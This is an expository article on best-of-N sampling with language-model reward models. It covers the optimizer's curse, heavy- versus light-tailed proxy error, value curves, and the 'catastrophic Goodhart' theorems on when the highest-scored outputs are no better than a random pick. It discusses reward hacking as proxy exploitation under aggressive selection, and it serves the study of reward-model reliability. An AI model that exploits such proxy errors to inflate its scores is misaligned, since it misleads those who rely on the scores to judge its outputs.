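# When discarding the highest-scored options reduces proxy exploitation under heavy-tailed reward error

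## Why would anyone throw away the options that score best?

Many automated systems generate a set of options, rate each one with an imperfect measure of quality, and keep the one with the highest rating. That option may be excellent, or its rating may be badly wrong, and it is hard to tell which from the rating alone. One remedy is to discard the highest-rated options and choose from the rest. This can remove the worst mistakes, but it can also remove the best option and gain nothing. The outcome depends mainly on how extreme the rating errors get compared with how extreme real quality gets.

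The standard example comes from language models. Suppose someone gives a model a hard maths problem and has it write 1,000 answers. A *reward model*, a neural network trained on human or automatic judgements of a language model's outputs, scores each answer, and the person sees only the one with the highest score. The source of the answers before any selection is called the *base policy*, and drawing N options from it and keeping the top scorer is called *best-of-N*. This method is popular because it is simple and needs no retraining. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that it often matches methods that need far more resources.

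Three quantities describe each answer. The *proxy score* S is the number the reward model gives it. The *true value* V is how good the answer actually is. For a maths problem, V might be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, while for an essay it is whatever a careful reader with unlimited time would conclude. The *error* X is the difference between the two, so S = V + X. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use the same split in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and trace the error to thin training data and human bias, among other causes. X therefore includes systematic errors as well as random noise, such as a reward model's tendency to score confident prose too highly. An error that all 1,000 answers share doesn't affect the choice, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

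### The winner's score is too high

Even if the reward model's errors average zero, the winning answer's score will be too high on average, because taking the maximum favours answers with errors that raise their scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

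Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, has three options that are all worth 0. Each score is a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so someone who believes it will be disappointed by that much on average. With ten options the average is 1.54. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

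Equal true values are the extreme case, but the result is general and the proof is short. Call the winner w and the truly best option b. Then

S_w − V_w ≥ S_w − V_b ≥ S_b − V_b.

The left inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the right one holds because w scored at least as high as b. The last expression is the error on b. The errors do not affect which option is b, so the error on b averages zero, and the winner's average error is therefore at least zero.

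The option with the highest score can still be the best one available even if its score is inflated, so inflation alone is not a reason to avoid it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who co-wrote an early paper on the same bias, says that the bias makes estimates of what decisions will deliver too optimistic but doesn't make the decisions themselves bad.

In Smith and Winkler's next example, three options are worth −1, 0 and +1, with the same unit errors as before. The top score is too high by 0.54 on average, according to Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaces the 0.22 given in the 2006 article. Yet the top scorer is the best option 73% of the time. Even if every wrong pick landed on the worst option, the winner's average true value would be 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The runner-up is worth 0 on average by symmetry, because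 reversing every sign swaps the top and bottom of the ranking and leaves the middle in place. Choosing the runner-up instead of the winner therefore gives up at least 0.46 on average and does no better than a random draw.

The usual cure for the curse is to correct the estimate. Smith and Winkler combine each score with a prior expectation about value, using Bayes' rule, which pulls high scores down. If true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the best guess at an option's value given its score s is

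s · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = σ, this halves every score. An option that scored 6 is probably worth about 3, and one that scored 5 about 2.5. The order stays the same, so the chooser still picks the same option.

The order can change when some scores are noisier than others and the chooser knows which. A reader's comment under Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of the nine reads 60. Anyone who takes that box gets five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 holds. Passing over the top score is right here because the chooser knows which labels are unreliable. An ordinary reward model returns only a number for each of the 1,000 answers, with no indication of how reliable it is, so any case for discarding the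 top has to rest on what very high-scoring answers, as a group, tend to contain.

### Light and heavy tails

What the highest-scored options contain depends heavily on how often huge errors occur. The *tail* of the error X is the probability that X exceeds a large number x, as x grows. The table compares three kinds of error.

| Error exceeds | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
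| 3 units | 1 in 741 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 27 |
| 5 units | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 148 | 1 in 125 |
| 10 units | about 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The normal error has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the exponential error, P(X > x) = e^(−x), and for the power law, P(X > x) = x^(−3) once x is at least 1. (The last two have averages above zero, but that shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.) The exponential error also has a standard deviation of 1, while the power-law error has the smallest of the three, about 0.87. The power-law error is also less likely than the exponential error to exceed 3 units. But it is 22 times more likely to exceed 10 units, a difference that a summary of typical error would not show.

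An error is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* if they become rare at least exponentially fast. Formally, Kwa and colleagues call an error heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows. The power law meets this condition because any exponential eventually outgrows x³. The exponential error does not, because the product shrinks to zero when t = ½, so it is light-tailed, though only just. The normal error is light-tailed by a wide margin.

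A power-law tail has the form P(X > x) ≈ c · x^(−a) for large x. The exponent a is the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With a = 3, as in the table, doubling the size of an error makes it eight times rarer, whether from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. With a = 1, doubling makes it only twice as rare. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no tail index. The log-normal, for example, eventually falls off faster than every power law but more slowly than every exponential.

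This matters because best-of-N selects extremes. Among 1,000 draws, the largest normal error averages about 3.2, the largest exponential error about 7.5 and the largest power-law error about 13.5. With a million draws, those averages rise to about 4.9, 14.4 and 135. More candidates give more chances of finding an excellent answer, but when the error is heavy-tailed, the largest error also keeps getting much larger.

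Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze best-of-N on problems with checkable answers, where it succeeds only if the highest-scored correct answer beats the highest-scored incorrect one. With many candidates, the upper tails of the two groups' scores determine which is higher, and average scores matter less and less. A reward model that generally rates correct answers higher can still select an incorrect one if it gives a few wrong answers extremely high scores.

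### Ten options and three ways to cut

A small made-up list makes the vocabulary concrete. The errors add up to zero, but one of them is very large.

| Option | Proxy score S | True value V | Error X | Quantile u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | +9 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 7 | +1 | 0.9 |
| C | 7 | 9 | −2 | 0.8 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| E | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0.6 |
| F | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| G | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.4 |
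| H | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.3 |
| I | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| J | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |

An option's *quantile* is the share of the base policy's possible outputs that score no higher than it does. Ten options give only a rough estimate of this. Best-of-10 picks A, which is worth 3, whereas a random pick would have been worth 4.8 on average.

*Trimming* drops the top share of the ranking, or the top few options, before choosing. Here, B wins if one option is trimmed, with a true value of 7, and C wins if two are, with 9. Because trimming goes by rank, it always removes something, even when every score is accurate.

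*Truncation* drops every option whose score exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 10, it removes A, and B wins again. If no score exceeded 10, it would remove nothing. Unlike trimming, truncation therefore requires someone to know in advance what counts as a suspicious score.

*Clipping* lowers every score above a limit to that limit but keeps those options as candidates. People easily confuse it with truncation, but the results can differ considerably. With a limit of 10, A's score falls from 12 to 10, but A still wins. Clipping changes the choice only when it creates a tie for the top score. With a limit of 7, A, B and C all score 7, and a random choice among them is worth (3 + 7 + 9) / 3, or about 6.3, on average. That is better than plain best-of-10, although A still has a one-in-three chance of being chosen.

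Cutting looks good on this list because the top option's score has a large error. If A's true value were 12 and its error 0, the scores would be the same, but trimming one option would lose five points of value. One list can't settle whether cutting helps, because that depends on how good the top-ranked options are on average over many lists.

### Rise, level off or fall

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Whether or Where?* with a *value curve*, Q(u), which is the average true value of options whose score lies at quantile u of the base policy's scores. Q(0.5) is the average value of options with a middling score, and Q(0.999) is the average value of options that outscore 99.9% of what the base policy produces. The curve depends on the scores only through their ranks, so stretching or squeezing them doesn't change it as long as their order stays the same. This is useful for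 reward models, whose raw scores have no natural unit.

Best-of-N reads a very small part of this curve. All N draws fall below quantile u with probability u^N, so the winner's quantile has density N · u^(N−1), and the average true value of the winner is

∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

With N = 1, the weights are equal and the result is the average over all options. As N grows, nearly all the weight moves to the highest-scored options. Gui and colleagues point out that with 64 draws, about half of the weight is already above the 99th percentile. In the opening example, with 1,000 answers, the winner comes from the top 0.1% of the base policy's scores 63% of the time. So a reward model could be accurate on 99.9% of answers and still select poorly at that scale.

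Whether discarding the highest-scored options helps depends on how average true value changes with score at the top of the range. It may keep rising, so that higher scores always mean better options on average. It may level off, so that increases in score beyond some point give no further information about value. Or it may fall, which can happen when the error has a heavy tail and true value does not, or when the error tends to be largest on bad options.

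Khalaf and colleagues list four ways true value can change as selection gets more aggressive, for instance as N increases. It can improve throughout, get worse throughout, improve and then get worse (which they call reward hacking), or get worse and then improve. The shape of Q limits which of these can happen. For example, Gui and colleagues prove that if the value curve never falls, the average true value of best-of-N never falls as N grows.

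Removing the top scorers and taking the best of the rest moves the choice to a lower quantile or leaves it where it was. If Q rises all the way, moving to a lower quantile reduces the average value. If Q is flat at the top, a small cut doesn't change the average value. Discarding can raise the average value only if Q falls somewhere near the top, and even then the cut has to stop in the right place. In the list above, discarding A and B leaves C, which is worth 9, but discarding C as well leaves D, which is worth 6.

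## What does a very high score say about true value?

The value curve Q(u) falls near the top when E[V | S = s], the average true value of options with score s, falls at high scores. The two rise and fall together because they plot the same average, Q(u) against the score's quantile and E[V | S = s] against the score itself.

Two assumptions keep the calculation simple. The first is that true value is bounded, so there is a limit to how good an option can be. A maths answer, for example, can't be better than fully correct. The second is that the error is independent of true value, so the reward model is as likely to overrate a good answer by 3 points as a bad one. Both assumptions can fail in practice, since some tasks have rare options that are far better than all the others, and a reward model may make its worst mistakes on bad answers. But a top score can be almost no evidence of high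 true value even when both assumptions hold, and the reason is easiest to see in that case.

### Two ways to score 10

Suppose half of all answers are right (V = 1), half are wrong (V = 0), and one answer scores 10. Either the answer is right and the error is 9, or it is wrong and the error is 10. The error is large in both cases, and the answer's chance of being right depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

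Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let p(x) be the probability density of the error, which measures how common errors close to x are. An option with true value v gets the score s only if its error is s − v. The weight on each possible value v is therefore the share of options that have it, P(V = v), times p(s − v), and the average is

E[V | S = s] = [Σ v · P(V = v) · p(s − v)] / [Σ P(V = v) · p(s − v)],

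where both sums run over the possible values. (If V varies continuously, integrals replace the sums.) When the only values are 0 and 1 and they are equally common, the odds that an answer with score s is right are p(s − 1) to p(s).

For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, these odds equal e^(s − ½). At a score of 10 they are about 13,000 to 1, because an error of 9, though extremely unlikely, is that many times more likely than an error of 10. The answer is therefore almost certainly right.

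The errors could instead follow a *Student-t distribution*. It is bell-shaped in the middle, like the normal, but its tails follow a power law. The tail index equals a parameter called the degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the density is proportional to 1 / (3 + x²)². Errors of 10 are only slightly rarer than errors of 9, so the odds that an answer scoring 10 is right are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. We can infer from the score that the reward model made a huge error, but we can infer little about whether the answer is good.

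### The Student-t example in full

At other scores, the odds that an answer is right under this Student-t error are

[(3 + s²) / (3 + (s − 1)²)]².

An answer that scores 0.5, halfway between the two true values, has a 50% chance of being right. The chance rises to a maximum of 75.8% at a score of 2.30, then falls to 60% at a score of 10 and 52% at a score of 50. Very low scores are equally uninformative. The chance is lowest, at 24%, for a score of −1.30, and is back up to 41% for a score of −10.

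The next table compares this with normal error (standard deviation 1). It matches answers by rank because the two kinds of error produce very different ranges of scores.

| Share of options the answer outscores | Student-t: score | Student-t: chance it is right | Normal: score | Normal: chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.76 | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 5.1 | 0.68 | 3.1 | 0.93 |
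| 99.9% | 10.8 | 0.59 | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| 99.999% | 48 | 0.52 | 5.1 | 0.99 |

The difference at the top isn't only due to the Student-t error's larger standard deviation, which is √3, or about 1.73. If the normal error had the same standard deviation, the normal column would show 0.68 at the 90th percentile and 0.80 at the 99th. The Student-t scorer would then be better at the 90th percentile, so a chooser who looked only at moderately high scores would prefer it, but it would be clearly worse at the 99th. This is because most of its errors are small, and a few very large ones account for much of its standard deviation.

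The decline after the peak follows a simple rule. Gui and colleagues show that if the error has a power-law tail with index a, then at high scores the average true value exceeds the overall average by roughly

(a + 1) · Var(V) / s,

where Var(V) is the variance of true value. In the example a is 3 and Var(V) is ¼, so the excess is about 1/s. That gives 0.10 at a score of 10 and 0.02 at a score of 50, which matches the exact figures.

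For best-of-N, more draws therefore help at first and then hurt. In the example, the average true value of the winner peaks at about 0.73 with 11 draws, then falls to about 0.58 with 1,000 and 0.52 with 100,000. Gui and colleagues find that the best number of draws is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the scale of the error barely changes these numbers, so the best number of draws depends mostly on the tail index, while the scale mostly affects how high the peak is.

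### The slope that decides the case

The normal and Student-t examples differ in how quickly the density falls off at large errors. The useful measure of this is the *log-density slope*,

ψ(x) = −d/dx ln p(x),

which is the rate at which the logarithm of the density falls as the error grows. If ψ stays at 5 over some range, an error one unit larger is e⁵, or about 150, times rarer. If ψ stays at 0.1, it is only about 10% rarer.

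To score s, a right answer needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong answer needs an error of s. The log-odds that an answer with score s is right equal the log-odds before seeing the score plus the area under ψ between s − 1 and s. This area is the evidence the score provides, and it equals the drop in the error's log-density from s − 1 to s. An extreme score is therefore strong evidence that the answer is right if the log-density falls steeply at large errors, but almost no evidence if the log-density is nearly flat there.

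| Error | Log-density slope at a large error x | Limit as x grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | x / σ² | infinite |
| Laplace, scale b | 1 / b | 1 / b |
| Student-t, a degrees of freedom, scale σ | (a + 1)x / (aσ² + x²) | 0 |
| Power law, tail index a | (a + 1) / x | 0 |
| Log-normal, parameters m and σ | [1 + (ln x − m) / σ²] / x | 0 |

(The Laplace distribution is an exponential distribution with a mirror image on the negative side.)

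Gui and colleagues turn this into a theorem with three cases. Write λ for the limit of the slope, and suppose that some options come as close as one likes to the maximum true value. As the score grows, the average true value of options with that score tends to

E[V · e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

This is the average over all options after reweighting them, so that each extra unit of true value multiplies an option's weight by e^λ.

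If λ is infinite, as with normal error, the best options end up with all the weight and the average rises to the maximum, however large the standard deviation is. A very noisy scorer with normal errors will therefore still find the best options eventually, but it may need an impractical number of draws. Even with the modest noise in the table above, going from the top 0.1% to the top 0.001% takes about a hundred times as many draws and cuts the chance of a wrong answer only from 3% to 1%.

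If λ is a positive number, as with Laplace error, the average true value levels off between the overall average and the maximum as the score increases. In the running example with a Laplace scale of 1, the chance that an answer is right rises with its score until the score reaches 1, then stays at 73%. About a third of all answers score above 1, and their ranking gives no information about which are more likely to be right. More noise lowers this plateau: with a scale of 3, it is only 58%, and taking more draws can't raise accuracy above that.

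If λ is zero, as it is for Student-t, power-law and log-normal error, every option keeps its original weight and the average returns to that of all options. λ is also the rate at which the logarithm of P(X > x) eventually falls. So under Kwa and colleagues' definition, whenever the slope has a limit, the error is heavy-tailed if λ is zero and light-tailed if it isn't. With bounded value and independent error, options with extreme scores are therefore no better on average than the full set, in the limit, exactly when the error is heavy-tailed.

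It can take many draws to approach this limit, though. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 512 draws, true values spread evenly over a fixed range, and six levels of correlation between score and value, from 0.5 to 0.95. With normal or Laplace error, the winner's average true value never declined as the number of draws increased. With Student-t error, it declined at all six correlations for 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 draws, even though this error belongs to the same class under the theorem. This is because the winner's advantage over a random pick eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/a), where N is the number of draws and a is the tail index. At 512 draws, this factor is about 0.08 for a tail index of 2.5 but still 0.81 for an index of 30. For someone who will never draw more than a few hundred options, error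 with 30 degrees of freedom is effectively normal.

A higher correlation between score and value made the decline smaller and moved it to larger N, but didn't get rid of it. A more accurate reward model therefore postpones the problem unless it also has a lighter tail.

### When the curve never falls

The theorem describes only the far end of the curve, but someone deciding whether to discard options also needs to know whether the curve falls anywhere before that. Gui and colleagues show that if the error density is *log-concave*, the average true value never falls as the score rises, whatever the mix of true values among the options. A density is log-concave if the slope of its logarithm never increases as the error grows. Normal, Laplace and logistic errors all meet this condition.

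The proof rests on a formula for the steepness of the curve:

d/ds E[V | S = s] = −Cov(V, ψ(s − V) | S = s).

Among options with the same score, those with higher true value have smaller errors. If ψ never decreases, ψ therefore stays the same or falls as V rises, so their covariance is zero or negative. The minus sign in the formula then makes the curve flat or rising. For normal error, the formula reduces to Var(V | S = s) / σ², which can't be negative.

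The same formula explains where the Student-t curve peaks. The steepness of the log-density at error x is 4x / (3 + x²). This increases until x reaches √3, or about 1.73, and then decreases. The curve peaks at the score s where the steepness is the same for the two possible errors, s and s − 1. This happens when s(s − 1) = 3, so s is about 2.30. Above that score, the log-density is steeper at a right answer's smaller error than at a wrong answer's larger one, so raising the score makes a wrong answer more likely.

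Log-concavity is also necessary, since Gui and colleagues prove that for any error density that isn't log-concave, the curve falls somewhere for some pair of true values. Discarding can help only where the curve falls, so if errors are log-concave and independent of value, discarding the top-scored options can't raise the average true value of the choice, however many options there are.

A light tail isn't enough for that guarantee. For example, a reward model might have normal errors but also give a bonus of about 5 points to one answer in twenty, right or wrong, perhaps because the answer contains a particular phrase. Its errors are still light-tailed, but their density has a second bump around 5. An answer that scores 3 is right 88% of the time, but one that scores 4.5 is right only 29% of the time, because wrong answers with the bonus are common at that score and right answers without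 it are rare. The chance of being right rises again to 82% at a score of 7 and 99% at 10. Discarding the highest-scored answers would be a mistake with this scorer, because the unreliable scores are in a band below the top.

The reverse can happen when nearly all of a scorer's errors are normally distributed. Suppose 99% of errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% come from the Student-t distribution above. The chance of being right climbs to 0.95 at a score of 4, almost what it would be without the rare errors, then drops to 0.67 at a score of 6 and 0.60 at 10. Only about one answer in 1,100 scores above 4 and about one in 16,000 scores above 6, so a person choosing among a few hundred answers would probably never notice the drop. Gui and colleagues prove that if any fixed share of the errors has a power-law tail, the average true value of the highest-scored answers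 eventually returns to the overall average, and making that share smaller only delays this.

### The top is no worse than a random pick

Heavy-tailed error does not make the top of the ranking bad if the error is independent of true value. In the Student-t example, even an answer that scores 50 is right slightly more often than one picked at random.

On average, best-of-N does at least as well as a random pick, for any N and any error that is independent of true value. Whatever the other options score, an option with one more unit of true value needs one unit less error to beat them. Because error doesn't depend on value, better options win at least as often as worse ones, so the winner's average true value is at least the average of all options. The same reasoning applies to the group of all options above any given score. Options at a single score can still be worse than average, as the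 answers at 4.5 in the bonus example are.

So the harm from heavy-tailed error is a missed chance to choose a better answer. Someone who draws 100,000 answers under the Student-t error and keeps the top scorer gets one that is right 52% of the time, about the same as with a single draw. The same batch contains thousands of answers with scores close to 2.3, and about 76% of those are right. This gap of 24 percentage points is the entire case for discarding the top scorers. It is large, but it can't exceed the difference between the highest accuracy on the curve and the overall average.

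This requires the error to be independent of true value. If errors are larger on bad options than on good ones, even normally distributed errors can make the highest-scored options worse than a random pick.

### Statisticians had met this before

Statisticians knew long before reward models that an extreme observation can carry no information. Bruno de Finetti raised the idea in 1961 while discussing how a Bayesian should treat outliers, and A. P. Dawid worked out conditions for it in *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations* (1973). If the measurement error has a heavy enough tail compared with the prior distribution of the quantity, the best estimate approaches the prior mean as the measurement grows.

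This is a good property for estimation. If a living-room thermometer reads 900 degrees, a sensible person ignores the reading and still believes the room is at about 20. Best-of-N instead searches thousands of readings for the most extreme one and acts on it.

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) study almost the same model as the running example, with firms in place of answers. Half the firms have high skill (1) and half have low skill (0), and a firm's performance is its skill plus luck. They prove that among firms performing above a cut-off, the share with high skill returns to one half as the cut-off rises if and only if luck has a *long tail*. Luck, X, has a long tail if P(X > c + y) / P(X > c) tends to 1 as c grows, for every positive y. If luck exceeds a very high cut-off, it then almost certainly exceeds that cut-off plus one as well, so one unit of skill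 makes almost no difference to which firms pass. The Student-t, power-law and log-normal distributions are all long-tailed.

Their result concerns everyone above a cut-off, while E[V | S = s] concerns options at one exact score. The average above a cut-off is less extreme. With one degree of freedom, for instance, two thirds of the firms that perform above 1 have high skill, compared with 53% of those that perform above 10.

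Denrell and colleagues also simulated an industry of 50 firms. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. Each firm's skill and luck stayed fixed for as long as it survived. When luck was normally distributed, the share of high-skill firms rose over time. When luck followed a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, the share rose, then fell, and ended close to where it started. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to have high skill than firms that had survived 20. Anyone looking for a firm to imitate would have done better to skip the oldest survivors.

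The decline disappeared when each firm drew new luck every period, even though the luck had the same heavy tail. A firm then had to pass many separate tests, and the early ones, where the bar was only moderately high, still distinguished skilled firms from unskilled ones. If a reward model gives the same answer the same score each time, its error on that answer is fixed, like luck that a firm draws only once. Scoring the answer again with that model adds no information, but a second scorer with unrelated errors would work more like a new draw of luck.

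Two of the same researchers, Denrell and Liu, made a related argument about top performers in 2012. Hosie (2017), in *Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist*, reports that they simulated a game of 50 rounds with five million players and found that the top finishers were about five percentage points less skilled than players further down the ranking. The parallel is looser because success in that game could make later success more likely, so luck accumulated over the rounds, whereas here a single independent error enters each score.

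Hosie also describes Liu's later analysis of 7,000 listed US companies, in which the best performers of one year did worse the following year than the companies that had come second. Hosie attributes the whole pattern to regression to the mean, but that explains only why the best performers would probably do less well the next year. If skill and luck are both normally distributed, regression preserves the order, as Smith and Winkler's correction does, so the winner is still the best bet for next year. For the runner-up to be the better bet, extreme results must be weaker evidence of skill than merely good ones. That requires something like heavy-tailed luck, or firms at the very top having taken bigger risks than those just below them.

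## What if truly excellent options are rare and extreme too?

Unlike maths answers, many kinds of options have no ceiling on their true value. A few research ideas or start-ups may be worth more than all the others put together. A very high score could therefore come from a huge error or a truly exceptional option. If the error is still independent of true value, whether discarding the highest-scored options helps depends on which of these becomes rare faster as the score rises.

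### One large part

A score is the sum of two parts, V and X. When V and X are independent and their sum is very large, how much each contributes depends on their tails.

Suppose two standard normal parts add up to 10. A split of 5 and 5 is about 9 million times as likely as a split of 9 and 1. If both parts are exponential with the same average, every split is equally likely. If each part follows the power law P(X > x) = x^(−2) for x of at least 1, and the sum is 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 16,000 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50.

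With light tails, a large sum usually means that both parts were fairly large, while with heavy tails it usually means that one part was enormous and the other ordinary. Rhee (2019) calls these the conspiracy principle, where a rare event happens because everything goes wrong, and the catastrophe principle, where it happens because of a few catastrophes.

Probability theorists also call the second pattern the principle of the single big jump. A heavy-tailed error X follows it if it is *subexponential*, which means that for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

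P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x grows.

The chance that at least one of the two draws exceeds x is also about 2 · P(X > x) when x is large. The sum therefore hardly ever exceeds a very high x unless one draw does so almost by itself. A blog post, *single big jump principle* (2011), plots this for the Cauchy distribution (Student-t with one degree of freedom), where the probability that the sum exceeds x, divided by the probability that the larger draw does, approaches 1 as x grows. Nearly all heavy-tailed distributions used in practice are subexponential, including power-law and log-normal distributions.

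If true value and error both have power-law tails, an option that scores 10,000 is almost always either worth close to 10,000 or an ordinary option with an error close to 10,000.

### Two theorems

Kwa and colleagues prove one result for light tails and one for heavy tails. Both concern how the average true value of an option picked at random from those scoring at least t changes as t grows.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, that X is subexponential, and that for some p > 1,

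t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

The last condition requires extreme true values to become rare faster than extreme errors, by more than a factor of t. Under these assumptions, E[V | S ≥ t] returns to E[V], the average of all options, as t grows. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The name overstates the result, since the highest-scored options end up no better or worse on average than a random pick.

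The proof splits options that score at least t into four groups by true value. It uses a boundary h that grows with t, but so slowly that errors above t − h are hardly more common than errors above t.

- If V is below −h, the option is a rare one to begin with, and it also needs an error even larger than t. This group makes almost no difference.
- If V is between −h and h, the error did nearly all the work. The chance of a large enough error is almost the same for every value in this range, so the mix of true values is the same as among all options.
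- If V is between h and t − h, both parts are fairly large. The single-big-jump principle makes this so unlikely that the group contributes almost nothing, even though each option in it may be worth nearly t.
- If V is above t − h, true value did nearly all the work. These options are worth about t each, so they matter unless they are more than t times rarer than extreme errors. The condition on the tails guarantees that they are.

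Only the second group is left, and its average is E[V]. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier write-up of the proof, notes that a slightly weaker condition is enough. The area under P(V > v) beyond t only has to become negligible compared with P(X > t).

Theorem 6 covers very light-tailed error. It assumes independence again, a V with a finite mean and no upper limit, and an error for which

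P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | S > t] grows without limit. Normal errors meet this condition. Exponential errors don't, because for them the ratio never changes.

We can compare options whose true value is below 50 with options whose true value is above 51. To score above t, an option in the lower group needs an error above t − 50, while for one in the upper group any error above t − 51 is enough. As t grows, errors above t − 50 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t − 51, so the lower group's share of the options scoring above t shrinks toward zero. The average true value of those options therefore ends up above 50, and the same argument works for any other level. It doesn't matter how rare options worth more than 51 are, as long as some exist.

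Exponential error falls between the cases covered by the two theorems. Suppose error and true value are both exponential, with averages of 1 and ½ respectively. As the score increases, the average true value of options with that score rises and levels off at 1, twice the overall average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the error determines whether pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form). With independent error, "harmful" can only mean worse than milder selection, not worse than a random pick.

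### How much heavier the error's tail has to be

Theorem 5 requires more than a heavier tail for the error than for true value. Power laws show how much more. Suppose that for large values

P(V > v) ≈ c_V · v^(−a) and P(X > x) ≈ c_X · x^(−b),

so true value has tail index a and the error has tail index b. At a very high score s, one of the two parts is close to s and the other is ordinary. The odds that true value is the large part equal the ratio of the two densities at s:

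(a · c_V · s^(−a−1)) / (b · c_X · s^(−b−1)) = k · s^(−(a−b)), where k = a · c_V / (b · c_X).

If a is larger than b, these odds shrink as the score rises, so extreme scores are increasingly likely to be errors. But each truly extreme option is worth about s. Multiplying the odds by s gives what such options add to the average:

E[V | S = s] ≈ E[V] + k · s^(1−(a−b)).

If a − b is less than 1, the exponent is positive and the average true value keeps growing with the score, even though a growing majority of the options are errors. If a − b is more than 1, the extra term shrinks to zero and the average returns to E[V]. Once a − b exceeds 2, the term (b + 1) · Var(V) / s from the bounded case is larger than the extra term, but it also shrinks to zero. So at the far end of the ranking, discarding raises the average only if a − b is more than 1.

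This agrees with Theorem 5. For power laws, the quantity in the theorem's last condition is proportional to t^(p−(a−b)), which goes to zero for some p above 1 exactly when a − b is greater than 1.

The table shows the possible cases at a score of 10,000. The error follows P(X > x) = x^(−2), so b is 2, and true value follows P(V > v) = v^(−a). Both distributions start at 1.

| Tail index of true value, a | Share of options at this score that are truly extreme | Their average true value | Average of all options | What happens at still higher scores |
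|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99% | about 9,900 | 3 | the average keeps pace with the score |
| 2 | 50% | about 5,000 | 2 | the average stays at half the score |
| 2.5 | about 1.25% | about 125 | 1.67 | the average grows like the square root of the score |
| 3 | 0.015% | about 3 | 1.5 | the average stays near 3 |
| 3.5 | 0.0002% | about 1.42 | 1.4 | the average returns to 1.4 |

The row for a = 2.5 is the easiest to misinterpret. The odds that true value is the large part are 1.25 · 10,000^(−½), or 0.0125 to 1, so nearly 99% of the options with this score are ordinary ones with enormous errors. The remaining 1.25% are worth about 10,000 each, which adds about 125 to the average, while a random pick is worth only 1.67 on average. Discarding the options with this score would therefore be a mistake for someone who wants the highest average, even though anyone who inspected a sample of them would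 probably conclude that the top of the ranking is junk.

The same holds for a milder cut, taking the runner-up instead of the winner. With these tails and a very large number of draws, the runner-up is 25% more likely than the winner to be truly extreme, because its score is lower and lower scores are more trustworthy. But choosing it reduces the extra average value by 25%, because a truly extreme runner-up is worth less than a truly extreme winner.

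The gap of 1 is specific to power laws. If true value and error are both log-normal, for example, Theorem 5 applies whenever the logarithm of the error has a larger standard deviation than the logarithm of the true value, however small the difference. This is because the ratio of the true value's tail to the error's tail eventually falls faster than any power of t.

### The far end may be out of reach

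The tail indices determine what happens at extremely high scores, but a chooser who draws a limited number of options may never see those scores. In the table's example, only about one option in 100 million scores above 10,000.

The constant k can matter more than the exponent. Suppose 999 options in 1,000 are either right or wrong, worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and only the remaining one has a true value from the power law with index 2.5. The error is the same as before. The average true value is about 0.89 at a score just above 2 and falls to about 0.52 at a score of 100. It then rises again, as the formula predicts, but doesn't return to 0.89 until the score is close to 100,000, which about one option in ten billion reaches. Someone with a few thousand draws should discard the highest scores here, even though a − b is only 0.5.

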